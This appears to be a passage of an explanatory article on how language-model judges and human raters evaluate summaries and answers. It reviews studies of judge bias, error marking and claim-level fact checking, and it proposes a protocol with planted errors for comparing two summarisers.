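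Another test changed the substance instead. GPT-4 Turbo inserted a mistake into the reasoning of the better answer, so the judge should then have preferred the other one. Lukassen and colleagues give a detailed result for eight "typed decision models", which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each option instead of text. The typical model lowered its probability for the flawed answer by 0.83, a very large drop. The flaws may have been easy to spot, but these judges were clearly not relying on the prose alone.

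### Judges that agree with each other

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that language-model judges often agree because they respond to the same surface features, rather than because they recognise real quality. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks, repeating this at 11 settings of randomness, for 105,600 evaluations in all.

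One of the texts was a pitch to investors for a Chinese company that would tutor schoolchildren for profit, which China had banned in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and praised its formatting, and Claude gave it 9.3 and praised its professional tone. Song and colleagues then had each judge recall relevant knowledge, list its own likely biases and write marking criteria before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

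Song and colleagues tested the texts of two models this way, and the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. They take this as evidence that the earlier agreement was superficial. But judges who each write their own criteria will disagree more even if they all read carefully. In a follow-up test, giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, raised the correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate.

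Song and colleagues also point out that judges agreed less about texts from better models. The average correlation was 0.81 for base models and 0.76 for models trained to reason. There may be a simpler explanation than a reliance on polish. If the true quality of the texts has variance *v*, and each judge adds independent errors with variance *e*, the correlation between two judges is

*v* / (*v* + *e*).

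Base models sometimes write nonsense, so the quality of their texts probably varies more. If the judges' errors stayed the same size, about a quarter less variance in quality would be enough to cause the drop from 0.81 to 0.76.

The pitch still shows that two leading judges can miss the same serious problem, and there is better evidence that judges share errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) combined judges' verdicts by majority vote in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach the right verdict about 90% of the time. But repeated verdicts from one model had highly correlated errors, and extra votes barely improved accuracy. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

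### Relevant but wrong answers

A judge's score can also mislead when it doesn't measure what its user thinks it does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 737 legal questions in their own words. One automatic score, relevancy, used a language model to rate how directly each answer addressed the question. Another, correctness, used two judges to compare each answer with one written by experts. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

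The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevancy, but none averaged more than 0.45 for correctness. Across all 11,055 answers, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.08. The models averaged 0.07 for correctness when asked which judge drafted a 2024 ruling on the use of AI in courts, a question that an answer can address directly even if it names the wrong judge.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that a fluent, relevant-sounding answer is no more likely to be correct. But their relevancy score measures whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is fluent. Nearly all the answers were on topic, which also makes a strong correlation between relevancy and correctness less likely. The result is a good reason not to use relevancy to screen out false answers, but it is not direct evidence that language-model judges favour polished text.

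The same study gives some reason to trust judges that have a reference. GPT-5.4 scored a sample of answers from 1 to 5 by checking them against the ideas in the experts' answers. A legal expert, helped by two students, then scored 323 of the sampled answers without knowing GPT-5.4's scores or which model had written each answer. The two sets of scores agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 on a version that allows for near misses, and the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.88.

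When the judge and the expert team disagreed, the judge was usually stricter, whereas a judge easily swayed by good prose would have been too generous. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts rated 41.8% useful. It was even stricter on GPT-5.4's own answers than on other models', but with about 21 checked answers per model, this could be chance.

### Do stronger judges do better?

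Language-model judges seem much better than ROUGE at recognising a correct answer in different words. The ROUGE rule that Janiak and colleagues tested rejected many correct answers, while GPT-4o mini accepted over 99% of the correct answers in the hedging experiment, although the answers there were very simple. For summaries, Song and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.51 between people's ratings and G-Eval, an early judge based on GPT-4. That is well above ROUGE-1's correlation with faithfulness on XSum, but the two figures come from different summaries and a different question.

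The most relevant test of whether a judge can see past polish is LLMBar. Its adversarial examples pair a correct response with a worse one written to look more appealing. Yang and colleagues ran several judges on the whole benchmark:

| Judge | Share of LLMBar pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 46% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 62% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90% |

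The smallest judge did no better than chance, while GLM-5.1 rarely erred. Harmless padding also had much less effect on stronger judges, with the measured bias falling from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were more accurate.

Close comparisons are harder to judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare pairs of answers drawn from six that one model wrote to the same question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on nearly a quarter of these pairs when the order of the answers changed. People were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult pairs. A small difference in style could easily decide such close comparisons, though this study didn't test that.

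Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of the answers hardly affected the 2026 judges. To separate bias from chance, they took the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for the 2026 models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The effects of tone and citations were no weaker in the newer judges.

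The strongest models of late 2026 came out after these tests, and there don't yet seem to be any published results on whether style affects their judgments.

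## How can an evaluation keep good prose from hiding errors?

A well-written false summary can get a good score because raters miss the error, or because they notice it and like the text anyway. Scoring each quality separately addresses the second problem. To help raters catch errors, researchers have asked them to mark each error, check each claim or respond to errors that a model suggests. A faithful summary may still be useless, so an evaluation also needs to measure what the summary covers.

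### Scoring each quality separately

An evaluation can score meaning and grammar separately, which takes little more than an extra question. A single scale can mix the two, making it unclear how to rate a translation whose grammar is perfect but whose main claim is wrong. For example, on one scale used in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a 4 out of 6 means that a translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes.

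Asking separate questions about writing quality and faithfulness doesn't help much if one impression colours both answers, as seems to have happened when raters marked mismatched responses as factually wrong. Giving the two questions to different people is a partial fix. Someone who rates only faithfulness hasn't just praised the writing, though reading it can still influence them. Neither approach helps a rater who hasn't noticed the error, as Wu and Aji's crowdworkers probably hadn't.

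Scores are also noisy. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item within a short time. They also found that 9 of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to judge factual correctness and completeness. If a rater gives a summary 4 out of 5 for accuracy, nobody can tell which statement lowered the score or check whether the rater was right.

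### Marking the errors

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators highlight each error in a segment, usually a sentence, and label its type and severity. The texts were English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a completely garbled segment. Raters can't take off points for a bad impression unless they find an error, and once they mark a major error, its penalty is fixed.

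The table shows how five of the ten English–German translations ranked under four methods.

| Translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation (machine) | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

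Linguists made the human paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation system. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

Error marking explains only part of the change in ranking. Professionals who gave scores from 0 to 6 instead of marking errors ranked the ten translations in the same order, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The original WMT ratings also covered different documents for different systems and averaged less than one rating per segment. Expert raters and a more careful design therefore seem to explain most of the change. The choice of method matters more for single segments, where the professionals' two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.5.

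Marking errors shows what a system does well and badly. eTranslation lost fewer points for fluency than any other machine system, but came fourth of seven for accuracy. In the English–German texts, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with under 2% of fluency errors.

Raters can still miss errors. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that annotators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English translations when they saw two versions side by side. A check of 50 segments showed that they had left many of these errors unmarked when they saw one version at a time. When two versions differ, raters have a reason to check the source, but the comparison can't help when both contain the same error.

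The main drawback is the expert time required. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking close to their full one (a τ of 0.9) takes 951 rated segments per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Experts also disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of 0.584 and 0.412 for the two language pairs, still higher than with rating scales. The strictest English–German translator deducted nearly twice as many points for accuracy as the most lenient, so it helps if the same people rate every system.

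### Checking one claim at a time

Someone who is looking for errors can still skim a smooth sentence. Claim-level checking requires a verdict on every statement. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it on biographies of 183 people by three systems. A language model split each biography into short claims, annotators corrected the list, and other annotators looked up each claim in Wikipedia. The score of a text *y* is

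*f*(*y*) = supported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*.

On average, 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies were supported, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so one verdict per sentence would have been too coarse.

Splitting a text into separate claims should weaken the influence of its prose, because every claim then appears in the same plain style. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting for this reason, but neither they nor Min and colleagues tested whether it helps raters catch more errors in fluent text. Min and colleagues' annotators agreed on an encouraging 88% to 96% of labels, but the workers who checked short-story summaries for STORYSUMM also agreed well and still missed many of the same errors.

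Checking a biography of about 26 to 41 claims cost $4. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) paid annotators $2 for a paragraph of about 21 claims, which took them three to five minutes, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim. That may be enough time to confirm a birthplace, but it is hardly enough to establish that a source never mentions something. The annotators agreed on only 74% to 85% of claims.

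The score has some of ROUGE's weaknesses. Every claim counts equally, so a text with one false name among 20 claims still scores 95%. True claims can also combine into a false account, for instance if a biography merges two people with the same name, so someone also has to read the whole text. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the score as essentially a measure of precision, which means a text can score well by containing very little.

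### Letting a model look first

A language model can list suspicious passages in every summary for people to confirm or reject. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to recheck the labels in two collections of rated news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the article and the summary, quoted the first unsupported words they found and gave a reason. Two of the researchers then judged cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

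| Disputed summaries | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original label "faithful" | 17 | 61 |
| Changed to "unfaithful" | 16 | 56 |
| Original label "unfaithful" | 24 | 39 |
| Changed to "faithful" | 6 | 22 |

A SummEval summary counts as faithful here only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. If the new verdicts are right, all three experts gave full marks to 56 unfaithful summaries. This fits the other evidence that careful raters miss errors.

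However, the two researchers may have deferred to the models. They saw the models' reasons before deciding, and nobody judged the same cases without seeing them. In SummEval, they accepted all 34 errors that both models reported in summaries with a "faithful" label. They did reject 5 of the 25 errors that only Gemini reported. The procedure also favoured the models. If the researchers could not agree after discussion, a majority of five votes decided, and the models had two of the five, so when both models agreed, they needed only one researcher's vote.

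The researchers never saw errors that both the models and the original raters had missed, so the new labels may still be too generous. When GPT-4 suggested errors in the short-story summaries, workers caught more real errors but also raised false alarms, rejecting many faithful summaries.

Decoys can measure deference. Suppose that raters accept a share *a* of suggestions that point to known errors, and a share *b* of decoys that point to well-supported words. If they accept a share *s* of the model's own suggestions, the share of those that are correct is roughly

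(*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *a* at 90%, *b* at 20% and *s* at 60%, about 57% of the suggestions are correct. If raters accept decoys nearly as often as known errors, their verdicts provide almost no information about the text.

### What references are still good for

A summary that copies an unimportant sentence can pass every check for errors. Comparing it with a reference summary guards against this, because the reference shows what a competent person thought important. Researchers can do this without computing ROUGE. They can list the facts in the reference, remove any that the source doesn't support, and count how many of the rest the summary includes.

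References also help language-model judges when a question has one right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions. Experts marked 1,200 model answers as right or wrong. Five models then judged which answer in each pair was correct, using no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a correct reference written by a person. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (kappa) on questions the judge itself had answered wrongly.

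| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement was 0.78 without a reference and 0.92 with the human-written one. A judge therefore needs a reference most when it doesn't know the answer. These models are old, and a stronger judge would know more of the answers, but the same problem should return with harder questions.

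The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Across all five judges, agreement was 0.69 when they were given human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had subtly falsified. Verification matters because 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and check.

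A reference can also stop a judge from favouring elaborate prose. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge called Kev-4B lost 26 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, but the loss disappeared when the judge had a reference. But judges become too strict when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges using references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66.

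Summaries are different because an article can be summarized well in many ways. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language-model judges check a news summary for errors. Judges given only a reference summary did no better than judges given neither the reference nor the article (a balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565). Giving judges the article improved their precision, but adding a correct reference removed 82% of that gain. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because another language model matched the judges' complaints to the errors. Still, the result is a good reason to check coverage against references and faithfulness against the article alone.

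Labelled errors seem to be more useful than a model summary for judging faithfulness. FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. With nine such summaries per article, its balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without them. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. These figures leave out benign and questionable cases, and its accuracy falls to 77.6% when those count as unfaithful.

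FaithJudge's ranking of the ten summarisers was also closer to the human ranking, with 6 of 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard. But people must first label several summaries of each article, so the method only works on a fixed set of articles. It may also work less well on new models if their errors differ from the labelled ones.

### A protocol for 200 summaries

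Suppose a developer compares two summarisers, A and B, on the same 100 news articles, which gives 200 summaries. This is a fairly typical size. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed human evaluations in 284 papers and found a median of 170 samples and three annotators among those that gave these numbers. None had calculated in advance how many samples they needed. If A is unfaithful in 10% of its summaries and B in 25%, and their errors are independent, 100 articles give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If B's rate is 20%, the chance is about 50%.

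The following procedure combines the methods above, though nobody seems to have tested this exact combination.

1. Two editors read each article before seeing any summary and agree on the five facts that a reader most needs.
2. Three people rate the fluency of each summary from 1 to 5. They see the summaries one at a time, in random order, without the article.
3. Six other people, all experienced editors or fact-checkers, check faithfulness. Three of them check each article's summaries, and the same three check both A's and B's, on separate occasions and in random order. They read the article, then the summary, then a list of the summary's claims. For each claim, they choose "supported", "contradicted" or "not in the article" and give the number of the relevant sentence. Finally, they reread the whole summary for false connections between true claims, and mark each error as minor or serious.
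4. Two language models list possible errors. The developer mixes these with the errors that raters marked and with some decoys. The three raters who haven't checked that article decide by majority, with the article and both summaries in front of them. They see the suspicious words, but not who or what marked them or why.
5. Two more people count how many of the five key facts each summary states correctly.

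Nobody in this procedure sees which system wrote a summary. Step 4 hides the models' reasons because a persuasive but wrong explanation could sway a rater, and many errors are obvious once someone points to them. The sentence numbers in step 3 make careless verdicts easier to catch. Kumar and colleagues found that a similar rule reduced a language-model judge's false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but they didn't test it on people.

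The developer should report these scores separately for each system:

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | Share with at least one confirmed error |
| Serious errors | Number per 100 summaries |
| Coverage | Average share of the five key facts |
| Fluency | Average rating from people who saw only the summary |

Adding them into one number would let good prose make up for a false name. For the first score, let *m* be the number of articles on which only A's summary is unfaithful, and *k* the number on which only B's is. With *n* articles, the difference between the systems is (*k* − *m*)/*n*, and its 95% interval is roughly that figure plus or minus

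1.96 √[*m* + *k* − (*k* − *m*)²/*n*] / *n*.

If *m* is 8 and *k* is 20, B's rate is 12 percentage points higher, with an interval from about 2 to 22.

### Testing the protocol with planted errors

To test whether good prose still hides errors from these raters, the developer can add 40 more articles, each with one carefully checked summary. An editor writes four versions of that summary: fluent and accurate, fluent and false, clumsy and accurate, and clumsy and false. Both false versions contain the same planted error, such as "London mayor Sadiq Khan", an unsupported year or a missing "not". Each of the six faithfulness raters sees one version per article, ten of each kind, mixed in with the real summaries. The fluency raters should also see the test versions, to confirm that the clumsy ones are clumsier.

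If raters catch planted errors less often in the fluent versions, good prose is hiding them. If they flag accurate versions more often when the writing is clumsy, bad prose is making them doubt correct facts. With 60 verdicts on each kind of text, a difference in detection rates of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be chance, so the test can reveal only a fairly large effect.

If raters miss more errors in well-written summaries, they could rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A is unfaithful in 20% of its summaries and system B in 15%, but A writes better, so a typical rater catches only half of A's unfaithful summaries and 80% of B's. Ignoring false alarms, raters will flag 10% of A's summaries and 12% of B's, making A look more faithful than B.

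The test results also allow a correction. If a typical rater flags a share *o* of a system's summaries in step 3, catches a share *t* of the planted errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the accurate versions, the estimated share of unfaithful summaries is

(*o* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For example, if *o* is 20%, *t* is 70% and *f* is 5%, the estimate is 23%. The developer should take *t* and *f* from the test versions whose fluency is closest to the system's. This estimate doesn't depend on the models' suggestions, so it is a useful check on the count from step 4.

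The test adds 240 checks to the 600 in step 3. At seven minutes each, including reading the article, the 840 checks would take 98 hours and cost about $2,450 at $25 an hour. The planted errors must be about as hard to notice as the systems' own. If they are easier to notice, *t* will be too high and the corrected rate too low. One way to avoid this is to copy the kinds of error that raters missed in step 3 of an earlier evaluation and confirmed only in step 4.
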